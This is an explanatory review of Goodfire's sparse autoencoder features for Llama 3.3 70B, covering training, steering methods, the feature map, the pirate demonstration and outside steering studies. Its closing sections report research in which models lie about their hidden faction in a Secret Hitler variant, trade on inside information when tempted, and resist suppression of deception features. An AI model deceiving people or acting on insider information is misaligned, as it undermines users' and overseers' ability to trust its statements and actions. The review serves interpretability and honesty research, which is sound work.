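# Goodfire's sparse autoencoder features for Llama 3.3 70B: the feature map, steering and independent tests

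## How Goodfire built the features and how setting one changes the model

Meta released Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with about 70 billion parameters, in December 2024 for anyone to download. That same month Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), published a dictionary of features for the model in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. A feature here is a pattern of internal activity that tends to appear with some recognisable kind of text, such as pirate speech or the set-up to a joke. Goodfire also published a two-dimensional map of the features and demonstrated that raising one of them made the model talk like a pirate.

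Developers could use Ember, Goodfire's hosted API, to see which features were active in a conversation and to change a feature's value, which changed the model's replies. Researchers call this steering. In its post, Goodfire described the method only as "broadly consistent" with its earlier work on smaller models, so this account of the 70B features starts with that work.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

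A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, Llama 3.3 70B keeps a vector of 8,192 numbers and passes it through 80 layers in turn. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it, which is how later layers get the results of earlier ones. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and they call its value for one token at one layer an activation.

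The 8,192 numbers are mostly meaningless to a person reading them one at a time. The usual explanation is that the model represents far more concepts than it has numbers, so it stores each concept as a direction in the vector space, and the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to separate these directions. It rebuilds activations from a much longer list of units, under a penalty that keeps nearly all of the units at zero on any given token. Each unit is one feature. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from September 2024, describes the theory behind this as still largely intuition, with limited evidence outside toy models, although the success of SAEs offers it some support.

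### The method on Llama 3 8B

In that earlier work Goodfire took activations $x$ from layer 19 of Llama 3 8B, a model with 32 layers. An encoder computes the feature values $h$ from the activation, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the feature values:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature's value is either zero or positive. Each column of the matrix $W_{dec}$ is one feature's decoder direction, a vector with as many entries as the activation. The rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is a constant vector plus the sum of the decoder directions, each multiplied by its feature's value.

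Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|h\|_1$$

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second (the L1 penalty) is the sum of the feature values, and $\beta$ sets its weight. A larger $\beta$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Newer designs such as TopK and JumpReLU did better on some measures, but Goodfire chose the older design, partly for speed and partly because it was concerned that the newer ones produced features active on a very large share of tokens.

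Two numbers describe the result. L0 is the average count of features with a nonzero value on a token. It measures sparsity, and by itself it is no evidence that anyone can interpret the features. Fidelity measures how much of what the model needs survives the reconstruction:

$$\mathrm{fidelity}(x) = \frac{l_{SAE}(x) - l(x)}{l_{ablated}(x) - l(x)}$$

Here $l$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss on a text, $l_{SAE}$ is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation, and $l_{ablated}$ is the loss when zeros replace it. If the three losses are 2.0, 2.2 and 12.0, the fidelity is 0.2 divided by 10, or 0.02. In the formula as Goodfire printed it, 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as replacing the activation with zeros, although the name "fidelity" suggests that higher is better. Many other groups report one minus this quantity.

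Goodfire trained the autoencoder on Llama's activations over LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. It stored the activations and shuffled them so that neighbouring tokens of one conversation would not land in the same training batch. It also tried web text, which gave interesting features that transferred poorly to chat. Goodfire thinks this is probably because many features with a strong influence on behaviour are active on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, which ordinary web pages don't contain. Mixtures of chat and web text gave a wider range of features, but more of them were dead (never active) or nearly so. Many features from the mixtures were easy to interpret but seemed much less suitable for steering. Goodfire conjectured that a feature becomes interpretable during training before it becomes a good target for intervention.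 If so, a clear label is weak evidence that a feature will steer well.

To label each live feature, Goodfire collected pieces of text that activate it, whether weakly or strongly, and asked Anthropic's model Claude what they had in common. It then tested the labels in two ways. In the easier test, a grader uses the label to tell a text that activates the feature from one that does not. For the harder test, Goodfire found ten of the label's nearest neighbours in an embedding space, which places similar descriptions close together. A language model was given the label and had to pick the one true example from a set that also held three distractors, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Goodfire repeated this ten times per feature and concluded that its labels could separate even similar features.

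Both tests check whether a label predicts where a feature is active. Neither changes the feature's value, so neither can show that a feature labeled "pirate speech" will produce pirate speech. Goodfire acknowledged that many of the most influential features are active on punctuation, special tokens and other turning points in a reply, where Claude tended to describe the token and miss the information about context that the feature carried. Goodfire suggested that a pipeline that raised or removed each feature and looked at the effect might do better. Outside researchers later measured how reliable the labels for the 70B model are.

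### The 70B dictionary

For Llama 3.3 70B, Goodfire trained the autoencoder on activations from layer 50, again using LMSYS-Chat-1M. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, from January 2025, gives an L0 of 121 for the larger model and 91 for the smaller. The dictionary's width can be worked out from the size of the weights file, which Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists as 4.3 gigabytes. An encoder and a decoder for 65,536 features and 8,192 dimensions, stored as 32-bit numbers, take up that much space. The dictionary is therefore eight times as wide as the residual stream, and fewer than one feature in 500 is active on an average token.

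Goodfire wrote in January 2025 that it had evaluated the SAEs "on typical sparsity and fidelity metrics", but it published only the sparsity figure, L0. The December post, the January announcement and Goodfire's model card include no fidelity or reconstruction figure. This omission matters because an SAE can have an excellent L0 and still lose much of the information the model needs. Goodfire acknowledged in the December post that the SAEs capture only a fraction of the model's computation, and added that early evidence suggested scale was not a simple fix.

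Goodfire also reported a trade-off between steering and classification that shaped the design. In its experience, SAEs that are narrower and sparser than usual and sit around the middle of the model are better for steering. Wider SAEs nearer the beginning or end are likely to work better for classification, which uses the features to detect something in a text. Goodfire released one SAE at one layer for both purposes.

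### What happens when a user sets a feature

The reconstruction is imperfect, so an activation is the SAE's output plus an error $\varepsilon$:

$$x = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec} + \varepsilon$$

A crude way to steer would be to replace $x$ with an edited reconstruction, which would throw the error away and damage the model on every token. In the 8B work Goodfire kept it. Suppose a user changes feature $k$ from its current value $h_k$ to a chosen value $z$ and leaves the other features alone. The constant, the error and the contributions of all the other features are the same before and after, so they cancel when one subtracts the old activation from the new one. With $d_k$ for the decoder direction of feature $k$, what remains is

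$$\tilde{x} = x + (z - h_k)\,d_k$$

The model then continues with $\tilde{x}$ in place of $x$. In the 70B model, roughly thirty more layers process the altered vector before it produces an output.

In a two-dimensional example, the activation is (2, 1), the feature's decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the feature's current value is 0.5. Setting the feature to 2 raises its value by 1.5, which adds 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2) to the activation. The new activation is (2.9, 2.2).

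This method is called clamping. The user fixes the feature's value, so the size of the change depends on its current value. Additive steering adds the same amount whatever the current value is. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for the Qwen models, gives the common form as $h' = h + \alpha d$, where $h$ is the model's activation, $d$ is the feature direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the two methods give the same result in the example above, but only because the feature started at 0.5.

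| Feature's value before steering | Clamping to 2 adds | Additive steering with strength 1.5 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.9, 1.2) |
| 0.5 | (0.9, 1.2) | (0.9, 1.2) |
| 2 | nothing | (0.9, 1.2) |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0.9, 1.2) |

Clamping a feature to 2 changes nothing on a token where the feature is already at 2, and lowers it on a token where it is at 3. Additive steering adds the same amount in both cases. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a steering experiment on Llama 3.1 8B from November 2025, found that clamping brought the target concept into more replies than additive steering did, without harming fluency. It noted that this contradicts results on Google's Gemma models from AxBench, a steering benchmark.

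Goodfire's documentation does not make clear whether Ember used additive steering or clamping on the 70B model. In November 2024, when the software still served Llama 3 8B, the "set" call had two modes. Goodfire's *Advanced Functionality* tutorial describes "pinning", which holds a feature at a specific value, and "nudging", the default, which biases the model towards the feature. The tutorial also describes nudging as amplifying a feature where it is already present, which sounds like multiplication. In Goodfire's source code, however, nudging adds to the feature's value, which is additive steering, and pinning replaces the value, which is clamping.

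The mode setting was gone by the time Ember served the 70B model. Goodfire's reference page for the later software lists a feature and a "modification value", typically between −1 and 1, but does not specify whether the value is added or substituted. A saved edit in Goodfire's *Quickstart* for the 70B model records the pirate feature with the value 0.9 and no mode. In the December post, Goodfire explained the call with the words "we simply increase the selected feature's value", which fits addition, as does the earlier default. The Quickstart contains a small hint of substitution, because it recommends starting at 0.5 to enhance a feature and −0.3 to suppress it. The older code assigned the same two numbers to "true" and "false", which it allowed only when pinning. Addition is more likely, but the documents do not prove it.

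An Ember value of 0.5 probably meant half of the feature's observed maximum, although no 70B document confirms it. In the 8B preview, Goodfire limited interventions to the range between $-h_{max}$ and $h_{max}$, where $h_{max}$ is the feature's largest value in the texts used for labelling. The encoder never produces a negative value, but a user could set one to block a feature. Goodfire's November 2024 code also stores a maximum activation strength with every feature. The 70B Quickstart shows a feature for investigation reaching about 2.5 on a single token of a joke about an alligator, while the recommended settings stay below 1. If settings are fractions of the maximum, the same setting gives a large push for one feature and a small one for another, because features differ in their maximum and decoder directions can differ in length.

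### Which features steered well on the smaller model

In the 8B preview, Goodfire suggested features so that users did not have to search tens of thousands of labels. For a token the model had produced, it subtracted the average score of all possible tokens from that token's score and computed how strongly each feature value affected the difference. It then summed these effects over all positions in the text and offered the user the features with the largest totals. Ember later offered search by description, comparison of two sets of example chats, and Auto Steer, which picks features and values from a plain-language request.

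A high score in such a ranking did not guarantee an effect. Goodfire reported that some features were easy to intervene on reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. It conjectures that the model builds up some concepts over several layers. An SAE at one layer would then capture only part of the concept, and later layers would compute the rest as if nobody had intervened. If so, the problem comes from where the SAE is placed, and a better label would not fix it. The 70B dictionary also covers a single layer, so it could have the same problem.

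Suppressing a behaviour was harder than adding one. Goodfire often found "echo" features, which are active on much the same inputs as each other. The L1 penalty doesn't prevent them, because two features at half strength incur the same total penalty as one at full strength. Raising one echo was normally enough to bring out a behaviour, but users frequently had to set several to negative values to prevent it. Goodfire suggested self-repair as the cause, because later parts of the network may restore a single missing feature from what is left, but may amplify a single raised feature.

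Goodfire's November 2024 quickstart sets three joke-related features of Llama 3 8B to −0.4 each and then asks for a joke. The model offers to tell one, but gives a question about making wishes come true and an answer about magic dust, with no punchline. The quickstart shows only this one reply and does not try the same request with only one feature suppressed. The observations about similar features and echoes are also impressions from use. Goodfire did not count how many features steered well and how many did not.

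### Release, moderation and withdrawal

Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024 with support for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, and promised to release the SAEs behind it within weeks. It published the weights of both SAEs on Hugging Face on 10 January 2025. The model card referred readers to Ember for the feature labels.

The public dictionary is incomplete because Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the 70B SAE's features, roughly 2,300, before release. It removed about 30% from the SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. Both figures include dead features, so the gap between them does not show that the smaller model's features were more harmful. McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* lists the targets as harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviours. According to the December post, most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crime, which the SAE had learned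 from the chat logs. Safety researchers could apply by email for the removed features. If the public version has no feature for some kind of harmful content, the model may still have one.

In autumn 2025 Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAE features, began hosting the 70B SAE. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced feature pages, labels and the ability to run the model on new prompts, with steering available from 22 November. Neuronpedia's *Steering* guide describes steering as adding a feature to the model's activations. The labels on Neuronpedia are not necessarily Goodfire's, so two studies can cite the same feature under different names. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the description that Neuronpedia shows for feature 34001.

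By February 2026 Goodfire had added a notice to its research posts saying that its SAE demo interface and API were deprecated. The weights remained usable, and *AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for uncovering hidden behaviours in language models, used them that month along with Goodfire's feature descriptions. Repeating an Ember steering experiment is harder, because a researcher who has the weights and the published setting, say 0.5, still has to decide whether to add or clamp, and what the 0.5 is a fraction of.

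## What Goodfire's own map and demonstration show

The December 2024 post contained two pieces of evidence about the 70B features. An interactive map placed related features close together, and a chart showed how the model's answers changed as Goodfire increased the strength of a single feature, the one for pirate speech.

### How UMAP draws a map

Every feature in the dictionary has an encoder vector and a decoder direction, each with 8,192 numbers, and a screen has only two dimensions. Goodfire flattened the data with UMAP, a widely used method that McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, describe in two stages. First, the program finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each point and links the point to them with weights:

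$$w(x_i, x_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d(x_i, x_j) - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two points and $\rho_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour gets a weight of 1 however far away it is. The program picks $\sigma_i$ so that each point's weights add up to $\log_2 k$. With $k = 16$ that total is 4, whether the point is in a dense region or far from everything else, so most of the information about absolute distance is lost before the map is drawn.

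In the second stage, the program places the points on the page. Linked points attract each other, and each point moves away from a random sample of the others. This keeps many neighbours together, but the axes have no meaning, and the distance between two widely separated groups is a poor guide to how different they are.

The map also depends on UMAP's settings. A small $k$ tends to break the data into many islands, while a large one blurs fine detail. Another setting controls how tightly points may pack, which McInnes and colleagues regard as essentially aesthetic. The layout also differs from run to run. When they ran UMAP with a low $k$ on random points from a uniformly filled cube, it showed structure that the data did not have, an effect they compare to seeing constellations in the stars. This effect weakens as the number of points grows, which helps Goodfire because its map should hold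 around 63,000 features.

### What Goodfire reported

Goodfire picked out several clusters it found interesting. One covered biomedical knowledge, and there were several each for physics and programming. Features for placeholders, citations and name prefixes, which all relate to names, were grouped together. A large, detailed cluster covered phonetics and individual characters. Goodfire wondered whether this last cluster shows absorption, in which a specific feature (for the word "lion", say) activates in place of a general one (for words starting with L) that should also be active.

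Another cluster separated types of behaviour, with cognitive biases as the example. Goodfire said it had "not yet verified that they do in fact have distinct effects". A user who expects steering with two neighbouring features to produce different results because their labels differ is therefore relying on something Goodfire had not checked.

Many features for formatting tokens and for repeated parts of chats, such as the statement of the model's knowledge cutoff date, appeared as isolated points or small clusters away from the centre of the map. Goodfire gave two possible explanations. Special tokens often have very large activations, so their features may have large magnitudes too and lie far from the rest. Alternatively, the model and the SAE may have memorised text that recurs in every chat, which could change how they represent it.

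The first explanation depends on two details that Goodfire's post omits, which are whether the map shows encoder vectors, decoder directions or something else, and how distance was measured. Magnitude cannot be the cause if the measure was cosine similarity, which compares only directions. It also cannot be the cause if Goodfire projected decoder directions and had held them all to length 1 during training. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes this constraint as the standard recipe.

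A third possibility is that UMAP itself produced the isolated points. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) applied UMAP to the activations of a Llama model, using cosine similarity, and still got extreme outliers in three of six runs. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so large activations could not explain these outliers, though a badly configured UMAP might. Those plots showed activations, whereas Goodfire's showed features, so the comparison is only suggestive. Goodfire could have tested its first explanation by redrawing the map with every vector scaled to the same length.

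The post also omits the number of neighbours, the packing distance, any score for how well the features cluster, and any comparison with random directions or shuffled labels. Goodfire chose the examples itself and did not count how many features belong to a recognisable cluster. The map was meant for finding features to use in the API, so it presumably leaves out those Goodfire removed as harmful or dead.

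### From clusters on the plot to organisation in the model

Most of the research on whether UMAP plots can be trusted comes from biology, where each point is a cell described by gene measurements. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after flattening. On average, fewer than half the neighbours were the same. Rankings of which cell types were closest to which also changed, with a correlation of at most 0.4 with the rankings in the original data. They concluded that such plots do more harm than good in exploring data.

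Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reran part of that analysis and disagreed with the conclusion. They confirmed that a cell loses most of its exact neighbours on the plot. But they found that more than 90% of its neighbours there were of the same type as the cell, compared with less than 62% on a plot made by principal component analysis, a simpler method. They still want anything learned from a plot to be checked in the original data.

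This result suits Goodfire's use of the map quite well, because someone browsing for a biomedical feature needs the surrounding features to be biomedical but does not need the nearest dot to be the true nearest neighbour. Evidence from text is also encouraging. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) used UMAP on 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, represented as vectors by a language model, and got clusters for recognisable topics such as video games and mathematics. They also warn that UMAP can exaggerate separation. For example, in a plot of human genomes, a child whose parents come from different continents may land inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two.

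It is harder to tell from a plot how far apart the clusters are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that for t-SNE, a close relative of UMAP, any clustered plot could equally have come from data with almost no separation between the clusters. They have no such proof for UMAP, but they ran UMAP on a set of 2,638 cells and on an altered copy that kept the order of the distances but shrank the differences almost to nothing. The two plots looked much alike. They also took 200 points that were all nearly the same distance apart and moved them very slightly, and UMAP produced strikingly different plots.

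High-dimensional vectors can easily come close to that last case. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. For random directions in 8,192 dimensions, the cosine is typically within about 0.01 of zero, so the squared distance is usually within about 1% of 2. Bergam and colleagues chose their small movements deliberately, and random vectors would not normally form neat islands by topic. Still, because distances in high dimensions can be this close to equal, a map of this kind needs a control with random directions to measure how much apparent structure UMAP creates by itself.

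Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, ran such controls on another model's features, and theirs is the best evidence that clusters like Goodfire's reflect something real. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They grouped the features by which ones tend to be active in the same 256-token stretch of text, without using their directions. The directions alone predicted these groups with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above what random directions achieved. Groups formed by direction also matched groups formed by joint activity far better than shuffled labels did. One of the groups was mostly active on code and mathematics.

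These groups were very broad. The ones that Li and colleagues describe in detail divide the whole dictionary into two or three parts, such as code and mathematics versus ordinary English. When they looked for finer structure, where the step between one pair of features (Austria to Vienna) would match the step between a similar pair (Switzerland to Bern), they found mostly noise. So programming features probably lie near each other in Llama 3.3 70B too, but it is much less certain that a small cluster for cognitive biases is a real unit, because no comparable test covers it.

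A tight cluster can also be a single concept split across several features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that when a model represents something along a curved surface, SAEs tend to cover the surface with many small, partly redundant features. On a map, these would look like a family of related concepts. Their labels could differ because each feature is active on slightly different texts. This is another reason to test neighbouring behaviour features by steering with each of them.

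### Would another training run find the same features?

Training an SAE starts from random numbers. If the features were a fixed inventory of the model's concepts, a second run with a different random seed should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each feature in one SAE to a feature in the other, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector, and counted it as shared if both methods gave the same match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

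For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared between runs. For one with about 32,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and across nine runs about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features had good labels, so a single run probably misses some interpretable features.

These percentages don't carry over directly to Goodfire's dictionary. Paulo and Belrose got them with TopK SAEs, and found that the older ReLU design with an L1 penalty was more stable. Goodfire used that older design on Llama 3 8B and probably kept it for the 70B model. Paulo and Belrose also cite earlier work in which more than 90% of features matched between smaller SAEs of the older design trained on GPT-2. But overlap fell as the SAEs grew, and Goodfire's has 65,536 features. Goodfire released only one training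 run, so nobody can measure its stability from the published weights.

The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features had a close match at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already near its final quality. More data did not consistently improve scores for automatic labels. Good reconstruction and clear labels are therefore weak evidence that a feature would reappear in another run.

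Groups of features seem to recur across training runs more reliably than single features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) attributes much of the instability to the choice of axes, because different seeds find the same low-dimensional region of the activation space but divide it into different directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur while rare ones vary a lot, and that broad semantic clusters may be more consistent than their members. A second map of Llama 3.3 70B would probably also have a biomedical region, but with many features that differ from those in the first map.

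The number of features the dictionary has for some behaviour, whether four or none, could depend on the random seed, so it is weak evidence of what the model contains. This hardly matters for steering, since a feature that changes the model's output does so whether or not another training run would have found it.

### The pirate demonstration

Goodfire asked the model to talk about the Andromeda Galaxy and repeated the request with the pirate feature at different strengths. Claude rated each answer from 0 to 100 on whether it was coherent and sounded like a pirate. Goodfire called the unit the centiClaude.

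At a strength of 0.4, a little pirate speech appeared. The rating jumped at around 0.5, where the style changed completely. At 0.6 the model still got most facts right, though it was wrong about the size of the galaxy. By 1.0 many facts were wrong, and the model had converted quantities to nautical units such as knots and shrunk them to everyday sizes. At 1.4, above Ember's usual range, every factual claim was false and the rating was still high.

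The rating stayed high because Goodfire had asked Claude to rate coherence and style. A fluent answer in pirate speech has both, even if nothing in it is true. Goodfire pointed this out and suggested asking the judge model to check facts too, perhaps as a separate score. A separate score would be better, because a single number for several qualities doesn't show which of them has changed. Goodfire also expected other problems with such ratings and recommended that people keep reading the outputs.

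Goodfire did not know how steering damages the recall of facts. The pirate feature's direction may favour ships and knots over light-years, which would fit the nautical units. Alternatively, any change of the same size to the activations could disturb the later layers. Repeating the test with a random direction of equal length would help to separate the two explanations, but the post reports no such test.

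This single curve is fairly good evidence that the feature caused the pirate speech, because the request had nothing to do with pirates and only the feature's setting changed. A feature that only recognised pirate talk in the input would not have had this effect. The useful range was narrow in this case, with the full style appearing at about 0.5 and a factual error by 0.6.

The demonstration can't show how often other features work. Goodfire said it used some of its favourite features, and pirate speech is an easy target because a few words make it obvious. The post reports only one prompt, so the thresholds might differ for another question, and it doesn't report how much the answers varied when Goodfire repeated a setting. Goodfire also didn't compare steering with simply asking the model to talk like a pirate, which might have produced the same style with the facts intact. Goodfire wrote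 that Ember's newer tools made steering "much easier to use and more reliable", but it gave no measurements for this and said it would explain the method the following year. Outside researchers later measured the loss of accuracy on larger sets of questions.

### The limits Goodfire named

Goodfire gave two reasons why its SAEs capture only part of what the model computes. SAEs in general do not reconstruct activations completely, and Goodfire had trained these on a fairly limited dataset. It did not know whether the incomplete reconstruction was fundamental, for instance because some of the model's features are not linear, or had a more ordinary cause. Because the SAEs are incomplete, a concept missing from the map does not show that the model lacks it.

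The breadth of concepts surprised Goodfire because the training data consisted only of chats. People often discuss physics and medicine with chatbots. Topics they rarely discuss are less likely to have their own features, and the map doesn't show what is missing.

Goodfire also said that steering is hard to evaluate because the result depends on earlier steps such as labelling, so a feature that seems to fail may only be mislabelled.

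The last limit was the trade-off between SAEs suited to steering and SAEs suited to classification, which Goodfire thought newer designs might resolve. Crosscoders learn one set of features across many layers, so users might not need to choose a layer. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, so a user could use a smaller one for steering and a larger one for classification. The SAE Goodfire released for the 70B model uses neither design, and outside researchers have used it for both steering and classification.

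## Outside experiments that steer the model

Goodfire's pirate demonstration used one feature and one question. Outside researchers have since steered Llama 3.3 70B with many more features, on exam questions, in a game that rewards lying and on questions about the model's own consciousness. They usually changed what the model wrote, but had more difficulty establishing what the steering made worse and whether the change matched the feature's label.

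### Auto Steer against a plain request

Goodfire built Auto Steer because finding the right features and strengths is difficult in a model this large. The user describes a behaviour, such as "be funny". Auto Steer generates some texts that show the behaviour and some that don't, looks for features that distinguish the two sets, and optimises a value for each one. It returns a short list of features and values, which Ember applies while the model answers.

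Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer on 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, taking three from each of its 57 subjects. They asked the model to reason before answering and requested 14 behaviours, from funny, concise and empathetic to persuasive and misleading. Each question appeared under four conditions: with no request, with the request written into the prompt, with Auto Steer and an unchanged prompt, and with both. This gave 9,576 answers per model.

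GPT-4o-mini, the judge model, rated each answer from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour. Accuracy didn't depend on the judge, but answers missing the required answer tag counted as wrong.

| Model and condition | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
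| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |
| 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |

On the 70B model, Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour than prompting did, but accuracy was 13.5 percentage points lower and coherence about one point lower. The drops were larger on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy was about 20 points lower than with prompting and coherence was roughly half.

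The loss of accuracy varied widely between behaviours. Exam questions already call for formal answers, so both models scored about 4.9 for "professional" without any steering. Funny, emotional and motivational answers scored about 1 without steering and typically 4 to 5 with it, and steering towards these behaviours caused some of the largest drops in accuracy. Motivational steering cut the 70B model's accuracy to 36.3%, and educational steering cut it to 62.0%. On the 8B model, educational steering left accuracy at 24.7%, about what guessing would achieve with four options. Motivational steering only partly explains the 70B model's low average, since accuracy over the other 13 behaviours is still only about 76%.

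Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best overall balance. But on the 70B model prompting hardly changed the behaviour score, which was 3.11 with the request and 3.09 without it, so it is unsurprising that accuracy held up. The small change is strange, because a model of this size can normally be funny when asked. Perhaps the instructions to reason and to tag the answer weakened the effect of the request. The experiment is good evidence that Auto Steer harmed accuracy, but it doesn't show that prompting could have produced the same behaviour without that harm.

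The experiment also used only the values that Auto Steer chose by default. The pirate feature worked well only in a narrow range, so somewhat weaker settings might have preserved more accuracy in this experiment. Sprejer and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental in their abstract but later acknowledge that the damage may be specific to the default strength. Testing several strengths would show whether it is.

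Better feature selection might also reduce the side effects of steering. In *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a pilot from January 2025 with 10 behaviours and 30 open-ended prompts for each, Sprejer had Llama 3.3 70B choose three features from the top ten search results and set their strengths. On the 70B model, this generally beat Auto Steer on both behaviour and coherence, but prompting still matched or beat both methods on most behaviours. AxBench also found that prompting outperformed SAE steering, in its case on Gemma models. Arad and colleagues replied in 2025 that SAE steering improves when researchers select features better. *CorrSteer*, a method that picks features whose activity correlates with success on a task and then checks them by intervening, reports a gain of 3.3% on MMLU. Because it steers towards correct answers, this result doesn't show that a model can be made funny through steering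 and stay accurate.

Goodfire had promised a research post on its improved steering methods for 2025. Its blog lists no such post between January 2025 and February 2026, but the post may have appeared on Goodfire's separate research page. The closest match is Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), which describes steering experiments on DeepSeek R1 and doesn't evaluate Auto Steer.

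### Turning down deception

For safety, it matters whether lowering a feature labelled "deception" makes a model honest. Two studies from autumn 2025 adjusted such features in Llama 3.3 70B. One found that the model kept lying, and the other found large changes in its answers.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden factions. The prompt contains a transcript of five finished rounds and most of a sixth. The model plays the secret leader of the smaller faction, and two other players demand to know which side it is on. The model would probably lose if it told the truth. All 38 models tested lied at least once. The prompt begins with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win, so the result is not evidence that models lie without encouragement.

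For the steering test, DeLeeuw and colleagues replaced the political parties with snails and slugs. They chose more than 100 features by hand from Goodfire's 70B dictionary, including features labelled deception, dishonesty, scheming and identity, and set them as low as −1 and as high as +1. The model, playing the chief slug, still claimed to be a snail. By contrast, turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

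The study gives no trial counts for these steering experiments. Across the whole game, the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. The evidence on steering consists of a written summary and a few screenshots. The settings were also extreme compared with Goodfire's recommendation of about −0.3 for suppressing a feature. Steering some identity features reduced the output to fragments such as "I am" and "Who is", which are not evidence for or against honesty.

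Turning down single features may also be too weak a test. On the smaller Llama model, Goodfire had found that users often needed to suppress several similar features to prevent one behaviour. An appendix to *The Secret Agenda* reports that suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but badly damaged coherence. It adds that turning up a feature for people falling for deception could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise would not. Both observations appear in a note on experiments with SAEs for Google's Gemma models, so it is unclear whether they apply to Llama.

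DeLeeuw and colleagues say that features labelled as deception rarely activated while models lied. Their detailed evidence comes from the Gemma SAEs, where features such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive in most of the examples and only a feature for secrecy was reliably active. They give no comparable measurements for the 70B dictionary. If its deception features were also inactive during the lies, a negative setting would have had nothing to remove and would have pushed the model's activations in a new direction.

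In a separate experiment in the same study, DeLeeuw and colleagues wrote 149 prompts that tempted a 70B Llama model to trade on inside information. They sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found it without making it, or did neither. They compared average feature values between the responses in which the model made the trade and those in which it did neither, which they called refusals. The two groups looked separate on two-dimensional plots with both the 8B and the 70B SAE.

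This is weak evidence that the features detect deception. With 65,536 features and 149 prompts, some features will differ between the groups by chance, and the study reports no accuracy on new prompts. The top features it names, from the 8B SAE, concern quantity fields, securities regulation, financial transactions and trading code, so they could reflect the wording of the prompts or the act of placing a trade. The 70B model was also a compressed version, listed in the study's references as Llama 3.1, whereas Goodfire trained its SAE on Llama 3.3.

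### Deception features and claims of consciousness

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) got a much larger effect from features with similar labels. They told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focus and keep feeding its output back into its input. After the model replied, they asked whether it was subjectively conscious and told it to answer honestly. In each trial they picked two to four features labelled as deception or roleplay and set them either all between −0.6 and −0.4 or all between +0.4 and +0.6.

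The model said it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features suppressed, and in 16% with them amplified. Berg and colleagues argue that if these claims were roleplay, amplifying roleplay features should have made them more frequent. The claims became less frequent, so the researchers suggest that the model may be roleplaying when it denies being conscious. They do not claim that the model is conscious.

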